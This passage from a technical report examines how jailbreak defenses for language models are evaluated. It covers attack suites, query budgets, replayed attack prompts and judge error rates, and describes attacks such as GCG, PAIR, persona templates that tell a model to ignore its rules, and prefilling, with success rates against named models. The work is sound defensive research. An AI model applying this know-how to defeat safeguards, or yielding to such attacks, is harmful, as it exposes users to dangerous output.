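| PAIR | 69.5 | 23.3 | 59.9 |
| TAP prompts found on another model | 85.8 | 17.5 | 68.7 |
| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the answer) | 95.0 | 4.9 | 46.9 |
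| Input embedding (the attacker optimizes the vectors that stand for tokens) | 92.1 | 15.7 | 46.3 |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 9.8 | 31.7 |

On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. MT-Bench scores fell only slightly, from 7.60 to 7.53 on Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 on Llama 3. These were strong results for 2024, but Schwinn (2024) soon reached 100% attack success with modified embedding attacks in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*.

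The circuit-breaker column has a proper control beside it, the same model before the extra training. The Mistral Instruct column is not a control for R2D2, which was trained from the Mistral base model. Both teams give R2D2 an MT-Bench score of 6.0, but Mazeika and colleagues give Mistral Instruct 6.5 and Zou and colleagues give it 7.60, so R2D2 scores either 0.5 or 1.6 points lower than Mistral Instruct.

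The claim that circuit breakers work against unseen attacks also needs a qualification. Zou and colleagues did not train on the attacks, but they chose the training settings by testing on stored attack prompts for HarmBench's validation goals. This is much weaker exposure than R2D2's.

### When the training attack is also in the suite

R2D2 did better than circuit breakers on GCG, the attack it trained against, and far worse on PAIR. An average over the whole suite hides this. Mazeika and colleagues ran 16 kinds of text test on R2D2, seven of which optimize strings of tokens in much the way that GCG does. Grouping their results on the test goals gives these averages:

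| Tests | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG and its two variants | 64.1% | 3.8% |
| Four other methods that optimize suffixes | 61.7% | 2.0% |
| The remaining nine, including plain requests | 62.7% | 31.7% |
| All 16 | 62.7% | 19.1% |

The groups are about equally effective against Zephyr, so weaker attacks in one group don't explain the differences in the right-hand column. R2D2's overall figure of 19.1% depends heavily on how many attacks related to GCG the suite includes. For the same model, a suite of only the seven suffix methods would give 2.8%, and one with PAIR, both versions of TAP and stochastic few-shot would give 51.9%.

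An evaluator can report each attack family separately, with the control's score next to the defended model's. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) takes this approach to attacks on seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Of its five attack families, the one that disguises the request had the highest pooled success rate and had some success on every model.

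Whoever trains the defense should keep whole families of attacks out of the training data, not just individual attacks. R2D2 trained on GCG but not on the four other suffix methods in the table (PEZ, GBDA, UAT and AutoPrompt). Its ASR of 2.0% on those four is mostly evidence that resistance to GCG carries over to similar methods. A paper could truthfully report that figure as a result on "four unseen attacks", which would lead readers to infer broad robustness. Grouping attacks into families is a matter of judgment, so the evaluator should state where the lines are and why.

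Harmful goals should be held out from training as carefully as attacks. HarmBench has 100 goals for development and 410 for testing, and its rules forbid tuning on the test goals or rewordings of them. Zou and colleagues kept their training data clear of the benchmark by dropping every sample with a BLEU score above 0.3 against any of HarmBench's standard goals. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, so it catches near-copies but can miss the same request in different words.

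Overlap in subject matter between the training data and the test suite affects results even when no prompts are copied. When Zou and colleagues trained separate circuit breakers on six categories of harm, each worked best on its own category, and its protection in the others depended largely on how close they were to its training data. A defense can therefore generalize to new attacks but generalize poorly to new kinds of harm, so an evaluator has to test the two separately.

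R2D2's results also vary with the type of goal. GCG succeeded on none of the standard test goals, which are short self-contained requests, but on 23.5% of the contextual ones, which refer to an accompanying text. The training goals may have resembled the standard ones, or contextual requests may be harder for models to refuse in general, as GCG's success rates on Llama 2 7B Chat suggest (32.1% on standard goals and 60.5% on contextual ones). In either case, the two rates are more useful when reported separately.

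### A trained defense from 2026

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, follow several of these practices. Their defense leaves the language model's weights frozen and trains a small controller of around 10,000 parameters. The controller acts on attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. It multiplies the output o of each selected head by a positive factor:

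new output = α · o

A factor above 1 amplifies the head and a factor below 1 dampens it. The controller recomputes α at every token of the prompt, and training determines which heads to adjust and how.

The harness needs modified model code to run this defense, since loading the published weights would give only the undefended model. The controller acts only while the model processes the prompt, so anyone adding a prefilling attack has to decide whether the prefilled text counts as part of the prompt. Setting every α to 1 restores the original model, which provides an exact control.

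The larger of the two training sets has 120 prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful half is divided equally among plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, and GCG prompts. The test covers 2,115 new harmful prompts from nine types of attack, six of which were absent from training. For each model, the main results include a row with no defense, which makes it possible to spot failures that would otherwise look like successes:

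| Defense on Llama 3.1, 120 training prompts | Attacks rejected | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 99.4% |
| AttentionSwitch | 99.4% | 97.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 97.1% | 10.4% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters | 83.4% | 93.2% |

LoRA fine-tuning made the model easier to attack, as comparing its 83.4% rejection rate with the top row shows. Full fine-tuning produced a model that refuses almost all requests. AttentionSwitch performed well, although it also raised the refusal rate on harmless but harmful-sounding prompts from 7.6% to 14.0%.

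The overall rejection rate still combines the three attack types used in training with the six others. On OpenChat 3.5, another of the models, AttentionSwitch rejected 97.35% of the 2,115 attacks, so about 56 got through. If each type had an equal share of the prompts (235), those 56 could be spread across all nine types, or they could all belong to one type, in which case 24% of that type's attacks got through. The results for each attack, in Obidov and colleagues' appendix, are therefore the figures to read first.

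Their threat model gives the attacker full knowledge of the language model's weights. However, they compare versions of the defense on individual prompts where the versions disagree, so each version received the same text. This suggests that they computed the GCG strings once and replayed them. If so, the GCG result is a lower bound on what an attacker with access to the weights could achieve by running GCG on the defended model itself.

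## Choosing the fixed attack suite

An evaluator first has to decide which harmful goals to test, which families of attack to include, whether to replay stored prompts or run each attack afresh, and how many queries to allow. The evaluator also needs a baseline to compare the attacks against. The obvious one is the plain request, which is the harmful goal sent to the model without an attack.

### Harmful goals

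Chao and colleagues wanted 100 distinct goals that a model could fulfil in text, because earlier lists contained duplicates and impossible requests. They took 18 goals from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or the competition that preceded it, and wrote the other 55 themselves. PAIR's success rate against Vicuna varied with the source of the goals, from 83% on the AdvBench goals to 58% on the new ones, and was 69% on the full list. Chao and colleagues attribute such gaps mostly to the different mix of topics in each source.

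Hong and colleagues chose goals by difficulty, taking 50 that undefended models often answer and 50 that they rarely answer from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AIR-Bench, another collection of harmful requests. The first 50 leave room for a defense to reduce the number of harmful answers, and the other 50 leave room for an attack to increase it. Because the overall percentage depends partly on the even split, differences between runs are more informative than the percentage itself.

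Some goals may not break a developer's current rules. Luo and Han noticed that even newer models answered JailbreakBench goals posed without an attack, and they suggest that updated policies may no longer forbid some of them. GuidedBench, a newer collection, avoids this problem by including only goals that modern models refuse when asked directly. Luo and Han kept the JailbreakBench goals and counted every answer as undesirable. This is fine for comparing defenses, though it probably raises all the scores a little.

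### Attack families

Most suites consist of published attacks, so the rules for including an attack matter. Hong and colleagues include only methods that apply to any target model and don't need a specially fine-tuned assistant model, and they prioritize attacks with public code. These rules make the suite easier to reproduce, but they also exclude any attack tailored to one system.

*AutoJailbreak* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) excluded two families of attacks for fairness: prompts in rare languages or artistic fonts, which some models can't read, and prompts transferred from a different model, which lose some of their effect. Luo and Han include translated prompts and transferred suffixes. Their results show how much the first exclusion can matter, since translated requests succeeded on 71% of goals against Llama 2 and on none against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

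Lu and colleagues also object to benchmarks built from existing attacks. They argue that such a benchmark does not contain the strongest possible attack, and so cannot measure robustness accurately. They combined parts of several published attacks into two stronger ones, which they propose as a minimum test. These can raise the lower bound, but they are still a fixed list, designed without looking at the defense being tested.

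### Replaying stored attacks

JailbreakBench includes a public repository of attack prompts, which researchers can load with a line or two of code. The repository holds prompts from GCG, PAIR, random search and a popular hand-written template called AIM. Each record contains the goal, the prompt, the model's answer, the judge's verdict, and the number of queries and tokens the attack used. Chao and colleagues hoped that developers would train models on these prompts, so an evaluator should check whether a defense was trained on them.

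A typical use of the repository comes from Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratories. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, proposed a defense called RESTA. It adds random noise to the vectors that represent the user's text, runs ten noisy copies, and lets them vote on each of the first 20 tokens of the answer. The team tested it on 100 GCG prompts, 82 PAIR prompts and 100 random-search prompts for Vicuna, and on 100 random-search prompts for Llama 2, all from the repository:

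| Stored prompts | Undefended ASR, Chao and colleagues | Undefended ASR, Hase and colleagues | ASR with RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Vicuna | 80% | 94% | 2% or 9%, depending on noise level |
| PAIR, Vicuna | 69% | 84.1% | 30.4% or 50%, depending on noise level |
| Random search, Vicuna | 89% | 96% | 44% |
| Random search, Llama 2 | 90% | 69% | 0% |

The two undefended columns differ although the prompts are the same. For PAIR, the difference comes from the denominator, since 69 successes are 69% of 100 goals but 84.1% of 82 stored prompts. The other gaps presumably come from the scoring or the generation settings. Both teams used Llama 3 70B as judge, but Hase and colleagues gave it only the answer, not the harmful goal. They also copied two scores for SmoothLLM, the rival defense, from JailbreakBench, so different judges scored the two defenses in those rows.

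Replaying prompts takes so little compute that a team can try many settings of a defense on the same ones, which makes overfitting easy. Hase and colleagues tried four types of noise at many strengths and report different choices for different attacks. Against GCG and PAIR, they list noise that only lengthens or shortens each vector. Against random search, they list a softer variant of that noise on Vicuna and noise at right angles to the vector on Llama 2. A deployed defense would need one setting for every attack, since its operators can't know which one is coming. Hase and colleagues reasonably call their results an initial proof of concept.

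#### What replay saves

The number of queries a fixed suite saves depends on the attack. GCG tries 512 candidate strings at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries for one goal, so a fresh run over 100 goals takes 25.6 million queries. Replaying the stored prompts takes 100 queries. Few teams could repeat the full attack for every version of a defense, especially if the defense multiplies the computation needed for each answer.

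PAIR, however, needed only 34 queries per goal on Vicuna. Random search needed two, not counting the earlier work on its template and starting suffix. Re-running either attack on 100 goals takes at most a few thousand queries. Replaying these two saves few queries and gives up the feedback from the defended system that guides their search. An evaluator on a budget could reasonably replay GCG and re-run the rest.

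### The query budget and the plain request

An attack that gets 80 tries at each goal will usually beat one that gets five. Luo and Han therefore set one budget per family and score each attack by

ASR@max_q = (goals on which at least one attempt within the budget succeeds) ÷ (all goals)

An attack's query budget covers all runs of all its variants. In the family with 36 queries, an attack with three variants can run each one 12 times, and an attack with nine variants can run each one four times. The budget includes only calls to the target model, not the computing needed to find a suffix beforehand or any calls to an assistant model, which Hong and colleagues log separately.

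Luo and Han also sent the plain request as many times as each budget allowed:

| Target model | Average per try | Any of 5 tries | Any of 15 | Any of 36 | Any of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 33% | 58% | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 46% | 56% | 63% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 5% | 5% | 6% | 9% |

On Vicuna, making the plain request 80 times worked better than TAP, which reached a 75% success rate with the same budget. Without the plain request in the table, TAP would have looked like a strong attack.

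Repetition helps much less on GPT-4o. If every goal had the same 4.6% chance of an answer on each try, 80 tries would succeed on about 98% of the goals. The measured figure is 11%, so GPT-4o must answer a few goals repeatedly and refuse nearly all the others. The goals it answers may well be the ones that its developer no longer forbids.

Hong and colleagues measure an attack's lift, which is its ASR minus that of the plain request. Lift combines two opposite effects, because an attack turns some safe answers into harmful ones but can also turn harmful answers into safe ones, sometimes because the model has trouble understanding the rewritten request. On their six hosted models, the black-box attacks turned safe answers harmful for 20.4% of prompts and harmful answers safe for 4.2%. On five smaller open-weight models, the figures for the same attacks were 21.2% and 20.3%. The lift is therefore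 about 16 points on the hosted models and about one point on the others, although the attacks produced new harm at nearly the same rate. An evaluator who looked only at the ASR could mistake a model's failure to understand the rewritten request for safety.

### From 19 attacks to five

Luo and Han used these budgets to select their suite. They ran 19 attacks on six undefended models: Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They grouped the attacks into five families and looked for a small set of effective ones in each. The percentages are averages over the six models:

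| Family | Attacks | Queries per goal | Plain request | Best attack | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes computed on other models | 5 | 15 | 30.0% | 59.2% | Adaptive, DSN |
| Instructions about the style of the answer | 3 | 5 | 22.7% | 49.5% | Refusal |
| Personas | 3 | 5 | 22.7% | 38.5% | None |
| Disguised requests | 4 | 36 | 34.3% | 92.5% | SeqBreak |
| Prompts written by another model | 4 | 80 | 36.8% | 76.2% | ReNeLLM |

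The budgets are equal only within a family. The table doesn't show that disguise beats style instructions by 43 points, because one attack had 36 tries and the other had five. Each attack can still be compared with the plain request in its own row.

Keeping two attacks from the first family was a good decision. Adaptive succeeded on 100% of goals against Llama 3.1 but only 2% against Llama 2, while DSN succeeded on 30% against Llama 3.1 and 97% against Llama 2. Keeping only one attack from other families lost some information. For example, TAP reached 17% on Claude Sonnet 4 and ReNeLLM reached 12%, but the suite includes only ReNeLLM from that family because it had the better average.

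Using the five representative attacks instead of all 19 reduces the maximum number of queries per goal from 569 to 151. Luo and Han then tested 33 single-stage defense configurations on two models with 100 goals, which took at most about 1.0 million attack prompts. With all 19 attacks, it would have taken up to about 3.8 million.

### How a suite ages

Persona templates tell the model to play a character who ignores its rules. They were among the best-known jailbreaks of 2023, but Luo and Han dropped the whole family. On GPT-4o, all three templates succeeded on 0% of the goals, while the plain request succeeded on 7%. On Claude Sonnet 4, the best template reached 1% and the plain request 5%. The templates lowered the attacker's success because they led the models to refuse goals they would otherwise have answered. The effect was larger on GPT-3.5, where the AIM template lowered success from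 46% to 2%.

Luo and Han think developers have trained newer models against fixed personas. There were signs of this in 2024. Chao and colleagues found that the AIM persona worked on 90% of goals against Vicuna and on none against Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and suspected that OpenAI had patched it because it was popular. Lu and colleagues also thought further training could easily counter hand-written templates.

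Publishing attack prompts may make them stop working sooner. GCG suffixes computed on Vicuna succeeded on 47% of goals against GPT-3.5. After Chao and colleagues released the prompts, the success rate on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. But Luo and Han reached 99% on a later version of GPT-3.5 with five GCG suffixes and 15 tries per goal. The comparison is loose, since plain requests alone reached 56% in their test and the judges differed, but it suggests that stored prompts can stop working well before the method that produced them does.

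A defense tested on an outdated suite gets credit for blocking prompts that the model would have refused anyway. An evaluator can catch this by running every attack and the plain request on the undefended model in each evaluation, and marking the attacks that no longer succeed more often than the plain request. This check has to use the same models the defense will run on. Luo and Han dropped personas based on results from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but compared defenses on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, where the best persona template still had success rates of 99% and 64%. Their defense scores therefore leave out an attack family that worked on both test models.

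### Attacks that only look weak

Selecting attacks on undefended models assumes that the strongest attacks there are also the strongest against a defense. Luo and Han concede that this may miss attacks suited to particular defenses. Replay results from Chao and colleagues show that it can. One of their wrappers replaces each word with a synonym with a probability of 5%. On Vicuna it changed the order of the attacks completely:

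| Stored attack | No defense | Synonym substitution |
|---|---|---|
| AIM template | 90% | 17% |
| Random search | 89% | 2% |
| GCG | 80% | 11% |
| PAIR | 69% | 22% |

PAIR was the weakest attack without the defense and the strongest with it. If the evaluators had kept only the two attacks that scored highest without the defense, they would have reported a highest ASR of 17% instead of 22%. The difference is small here, but readers could not have detected it from the shorter table, because PAIR's score would have been missing.

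Luo and Han say that testing all attacks against all defenses is too expensive. A partial remedy would be to run the 14 discarded attacks at the end, against only the three defense combinations they recommend. On both test models, this would take about 250,000 prompts, a quarter of what the main comparison needed. The suite would still be fixed, but leaving attacks out of the main comparison could no longer hide a recommended combination's weakness to them.

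### Too little success to reduce

A defense can only reduce attack success if some attacks work without it. In Luo and Han's tests, attacks almost never succeeded against the strongest proprietary models. They measure a defense by the percentage reduction in ASR, which is undefined when the starting ASR is zero. Hase and colleagues had the same problem with Llama 2. They left out the stored GCG and PAIR prompts for that model because the repository listed success rates of 3% and 0%, respectively.

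The floor can affect one attack and spare another on the same model. Against GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2026, Luo and Han's five attacks had these undefended success rates on 200 HarmBench goals:

| Attack | Undefended ASR | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 74% | 148 |
| ReNeLLM | 52% | 104 |
| SeqBreak | 7.5% | 15 |
| Refusal | 5% | 10 |
| DSN | 2% | 4 |

DSN starts with only four successes, so if one survives the defense, the measured reduction falls from 100% to 75%. Chance also matters more when successes are this rare. An attack with an independent 2% chance of success on each goal fails on all 100 goals of a test set about 13% of the time, so a useless defense could appear perfect.

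Attacks succeed often enough on weaker models to measure a defense's effect, but the result then describes those models. Luo and Han compared defenses mainly on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, then checked their three recommendations on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This is better than stopping at Vicuna, though both newer models are still small. For the strongest models, an evaluator could report the undefended attack success rate and say that the suite cannot measure the defense's contribution. A near-zero success rate for a stock suite doesn't show that such a model is safe either. On Llama 2, three attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time, but a fourth succeeded 90% of the time.

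### An "adaptive" attack from storage

Luo and Han's Adaptive attack is named after a paper on "simple adaptive attacks". In the original attack, which JailbreakBench lists as random search, the attacker searches for a suffix on the target model itself. According to their appendix, Luo and Han used only one variant, taking both the template and a transferable suffix from the inventors' repository. They sent this stored text up to 15 times for each goal without a new search, which makes it a replayed attack in this report's terms.

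When Chao and colleagues ran the search on Llama 2 itself, the attack succeeded on 90% of goals after an average of 25 queries, even though they had given the model a safety system prompt. Luo and Han's stored version succeeded on only 2%, without that prompt. The two teams used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain the 88-point gap. Prompts found on Llama 2 still worked on 69% of goals when Hase and colleagues replayed them on the same model, so age alone doesn't make stored prompts fail. They work less well when the target differs from the system they were found on, and adding a defense changes the target.

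A paper can therefore truthfully list an attack called Adaptive among its results without anyone having adapted anything to the defense.

### The cherry-picking argument

Luo and Han did not choose attacks to suit each defense because, they write, such a set "could be seen as cherry-picked against those defenses". If evaluators spend a month on an attack against one defense and an afternoon on an attack against another, the first defense will probably look worse whatever its merits. A common list at least puts every defense through the same test, and fixing it before seeing any defense results prevents evaluators from dropping attacks that beat the defense they prefer.

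This is a good argument when the aim is to compare defenses. It is much weaker when the aim is to judge how well one defense would withstand a real attacker, who can pick whatever works best against it. The common list also favours defenses that happen to work well against the attacks on it, as the synonym example shows, and developers can tune their defenses to a public list.

An evaluation's conclusions have to match its choice of attack suite. Luo and Han's design supports statements such as "on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, with these budgets, defense X reduced the success of these five attacks more than defense Y did." It doesn't show that X stops jailbreaks, or that X would still beat Y if the attacker knew which defense was in place.

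## Running the suite and scoring the answers

With the goals, attacks and budgets settled, the evaluator can start the run. The harness sends each attack prompt, new or stored, to the defended system and passes the answer to the judge along with the harmful goal. Mazeika and colleagues write the result for a single goal y as

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) · Σ c(f_T(xᵢ), y), for i from 1 to N

The attack g produces N test prompts, x₁ to x_N. The system f answers each prompt xᵢ with f_T(xᵢ), which is up to T tokens long. The judge c returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. For a wrapper defense, f is the model and wrapper together, so the judge has to score what the user would receive. With SmoothLLM, that is the single answer the wrapper returns after the vote.

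### Settings that change the score

Answer length alone can shift the ASR, so Mazeika and colleagues fixed the answer length T at 512 tokens. Chao and colleagues' harness stops at 150 tokens by default. Luo and Han allow 2,048 tokens, or 4,096 for reasoning models, to avoid cutting answers off.

A short token limit can raise or lower the score. If a model opens with a long disclaimer, a 150-token limit may cut the answer off before the harmful part begins. If it starts to comply and then refuses, the judge may see only the compliant start. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) suspect that the judge's error rate also changes with answer length. The ASRs in HarmBench fell as answers got longer, even though extra text at the end rarely makes a harmful answer harmless. A phrase-matching judge, for example, could make more errors on longer answers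 because they have more chances to contain "I'm sorry".

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. Chao and colleagues and Mazeika and colleagues set it to 0, so the model always picks the most likely token, which makes runs easier to reproduce. Repeating a prompt then adds little, because the answer is nearly the same every time. Luo and Han use temperature 1 for repeated attempts and 0 for the judge. A randomized wrapper such as SmoothLLM still varies from run to run at temperature 0.

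The system prompt matters too, as the two versions of "undefended" Llama 2 showed. Chao and colleagues don't let attackers change it or write the start of the model's answer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do both, so the scores Chao and colleagues report for such models come from a weaker attacker than the real one.

### Blocked answers and errors

When a filter blocks a prompt or an answer, the attack has failed, and the harness should record a 0. Errors are harder to classify. A request can time out, a guard model can return something the code cannot parse, or a provider can cut off the evaluator's access. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that sending harmful text for judgment frequently led to account suspensions, which is partly why it excluded proprietary models.

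A run over 100 goals might produce 10 jailbreaks, 70 refusals and 20 errors. The ASR is then 10% if errors count as refusals and 12.5% if the evaluator drops them. It would be 30% if all 20 errors had been jailbreaks. Counting errors as refusals favours fragile defenses, since a wrapper that crashes on strange input gets credit for stopping it. The wrapper deserves that credit if the real product returns an error message after a crash, because the attack has failed. If the product instead skips the filter and answers anyway, the harness should do the same. Errors caused by the evaluator's own network or account aren't evidence about the defense, so the evaluator should rerun those prompts and report how many never finished.

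The judge can also fail to return a verdict. Chao and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B often refused to act as judge when they gave it an existing judging prompt, so they wrote a new one. The smaller Llama 3 8B often refused even with the new prompt. If the code looks for a "yes" and treats everything else as "no", each refusal lowers the measured ASR.

Empty answers can cause the opposite mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which the judge flagged as jailbreaks answers that contained only an end-of-text marker or a placeholder for an unknown word. Huang and colleagues had to filter these answers out.

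### Per attempt, over several attempts, over variants

An evaluator who tries each goal more than once has a grid of ones and zeros, and there are several ways to turn it into a percentage. Let I(k, n) be 1 if attempt n succeeds on goal k and 0 if it fails, with K goals and N attempts on each. Luo and Han distinguish the average over all attempts,

ASR per attempt = Σₖ Σₙ I(k, n) ÷ (K · N)

from the share of goals on which at least one attempt succeeds:

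ASR over N attempts = Σₖ maxₙ I(k, n) ÷ K

If the attack comes in V variants, such as different templates, a goal can also count as jailbroken when any variant works:

ASR over V variants = Σₖ maxᵥ I(k, v) ÷ K

Here is a small case with three goals and four attempts each:

| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Goal B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
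| Goal C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These results give three correct ASRs, depending on how the attempts are counted. Five of the 12 attempts succeed, so the ASR per attempt is 42%. At least one attempt succeeds for two of the three goals, so the ASR over four attempts is 67%. An evaluator who stopped after the first attempt at each goal would report 33%.

If the four columns were four templates, the ASR over variants would also be 67%. Some papers instead report the ASR of the best single template, which is also 67% in this grid. If template 1 had succeeded on goal C, however, the ASR over variants would be 100%, while the best template's ASR would still be 67%. Chouldechova and colleagues found the name "Top-1" used for both quantities. Picking the best template on the same goals used for scoring also slightly overstates the attack's success rate, because the highest score is usually partly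 due to luck.

The choice of formula can make a defense look excellent or nearly useless. If a defense cuts the chance of success from 40% to 10% on every attempt at every goal, and attempts are independent, the ASR per attempt falls by three quarters, but the ASR over 20 attempts falls only from almost 100% to 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Because real attackers can usually retry, the ASR over several attempts is generally the better guide to security, provided that the report states the number of attempts, N.

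### Comparing unlike rates

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published studies often compare one of these quantities with a different one. In their main example, from 2023, Huang and colleagues compared an attack called generation exploitation with GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. Generation exploitation changes only the sampling settings. For each goal, Huang and colleagues sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and sent that to the judge. For GCG, they sampled one answer per goal, using the suffix the attack had reached after 500 steps.

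If the model complies with a goal 1% of the time, 392 draws have a 98% chance of producing at least one success. The comparison therefore can't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for the other. A fairer test would give GCG 392 tries as well, using the suffixes from its intermediate steps.

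They also reran part of the experiment, drawing 49 answers to each of 100 harmful prompts under every setting. The ASR for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the ASR over 49 answers rose steeply with temperature. At low temperature the model tends to give the same answer every time, so each prompt works nearly always or nearly never. More randomness lowers the chance of success for many of the prompts that worked and raises it slightly above zero for others, so the average stays about the same. But even a small chance per answer is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 draws.

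The same effect can make a sophisticated attack look better than it is. In 2024 Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, giving each method about 50 tries per goal but the plain request only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat the plain request succeeded 31% of the time and the best attack 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests 50 times at temperature 2, they got 83%. The judges were not identical, so the remaining five points mean little. (The prompts probably helped. Of the ten in the "political activities" category, Chouldechova and colleagues consider one a clear violation of the policy behind it, seven borderline and two harmless.)

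The defended and undefended systems therefore need the same N, the same temperature and the same rule for picking the answer to score. An evaluator can easily create a mismatch by accident, for example by copying the undefended figure from an attack paper that allowed 50 tries and then running the defended system once to save money.

### What the judge is supposed to detect

A judge needs a definition of success. Mazeika and colleagues count an answer as a success if the model did what the goal asks or clearly tried to, so malware that doesn't run still counts. They wanted to separate a model's safety from its competence. They are stricter about copyright goals, for which a separate program checks whether the answer contains the protected text. Under the first rule, a weak model can be "jailbroken" without producing anything useful, so the ASR measures compliance more than danger.

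They also propose three checks that a judge should pass before anyone relies on it. It should recognize an answer that opens with a refusal and then complies, reject random harmless paragraphs, and reject harmful text that belongs to a different goal. Many of the judges then in use did poorly on these checks. The checks are especially relevant to defenses that change the style or order of an answer, because developers usually train judges on answers unlike these.

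Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 300 pairs of prompts and answers. Two hundred came from jailbreak attempts, and 100 were harmless examples from XSTest, a collection of innocent requests that resemble harmful ones. Three experts labeled each pair, agreeing about 95% of the time, and the majority label served as the truth:

| Judge | Agreement with the experts | False positives | False negatives |
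|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

They chose Llama 3 70B, which did about as well as GPT-4 and has open weights, so its provider cannot change or withdraw it. The percentages are consistent with the judge raising 22 false alarms on 190 harmless pairs and missing six jailbreaks among 110 harmful ones. With so few cases, the error rates are rough, and the false positive rate could plausibly be between 8% and 17%.

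### How judge errors blur a low score

Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula that connects the true success rate α to the one an evaluator can expect to measure:

expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real jailbreaks that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. For Llama 3 70B on the labeled set, TPR is 94.5% and FPR is 11.6%. At those rates, an attack that truly works on 90% of goals would score 86%, which is close enough for most purposes. One that works on 5% would score 15.7%, and one that never works would score 11.6%. Successful defenses should push attacks into this low range, where most of the measured successes would be the judge's mistakes.

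This calculation cannot be right for the benchmark as a whole, however. Chao and colleagues used this very judge when they reported that PAIR succeeded on none of the 100 goals against Llama 2. If each harmless answer had an independent 11.6% chance of a false alarm, a score of zero would have a probability of about four in a million. The usual correction gives an equally absurd result. Solving the formula for α yields

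α = (measured ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

and a measured ASR of 5% becomes a true rate of −8%.

This is because the labeled set contains far more difficult cases than a typical run. Chao and colleagues filled a third of it with harmless examples chosen because they resemble harmful ones. A well-defended model mostly returns flat refusals, which a good judge rarely misclassifies as jailbreaks. Luo and Han's data support this. They score with the HarmBench classifier, which has the second-highest false positive rate in the table. Yet translated requests, with a budget of 36 queries for each of 100 goals, scored 0% on both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the classifier raised no false alarms in up to 3,600 answers from each model.

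A judge's false positive rate depends on how many of the answers are ambiguous, and a defense can change that. A defense that replaces bad answers with a fixed refusal makes them easier to judge, while one that edits answers, steers them or lets them trail off into nonsense makes them harder to judge. To correct a score for the judge's errors, the evaluator needs to measure its error rates on hand-labeled answers from the defended system.

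#### The same judge on two systems

Using one judge throughout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge's errors can differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true ASR of 50%, and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. If the judge flags 76% of the jailbreaks and 16% of the harmless answers from the first system, its expected measured ASR is 46%. If the judge flags 90% and 30% for the second, the expected figure is 60%. A reader would wrongly conclude that the first system is safer.

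According to a table that Chouldechova and colleagues cite from a 2024 attack paper, changing the judge reversed the order of two real models. A rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

An answer's style alone can cause such differences. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that restyling the outputs in a dataset raised a judge's false negative rate by up to 24 percentage points. If a defense changed the style of answers with the same effect, and half of the answers were still harmful, a judge that used to miss 10% of the harmful answers would miss 34%, and would flag 33% of all answers instead of 45%. The defense would appear to have stopped about a quarter of the successful attacks, even though the number of harmful answers had not changed.

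#### A coin flip?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the harshest assessment of automated judges so far, based on 6,642 answers with human labels. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 goals from HarmBench. People labeled only answers that a judge called StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, 1,437 of those were harmful and 5,205 were not. (The percentages printed beside these counts appear to be swapped.) On a balanced subset, four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time on average. Moving the cut-off score didn't help, and neither did averaging several judges, because on some goals nearly all the judges agreed and were wrong.

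The title overstates what the audit can show. The sample contains only answers that one judge had already flagged, so it leaves out the many plain refusals, and a judge that does no better than chance on the remaining answers can still be accurate over a whole run. The finding is still serious because an ASR counts the answers a judge has flagged, and nearly four in five of the flagged answers in this sample were harmless.

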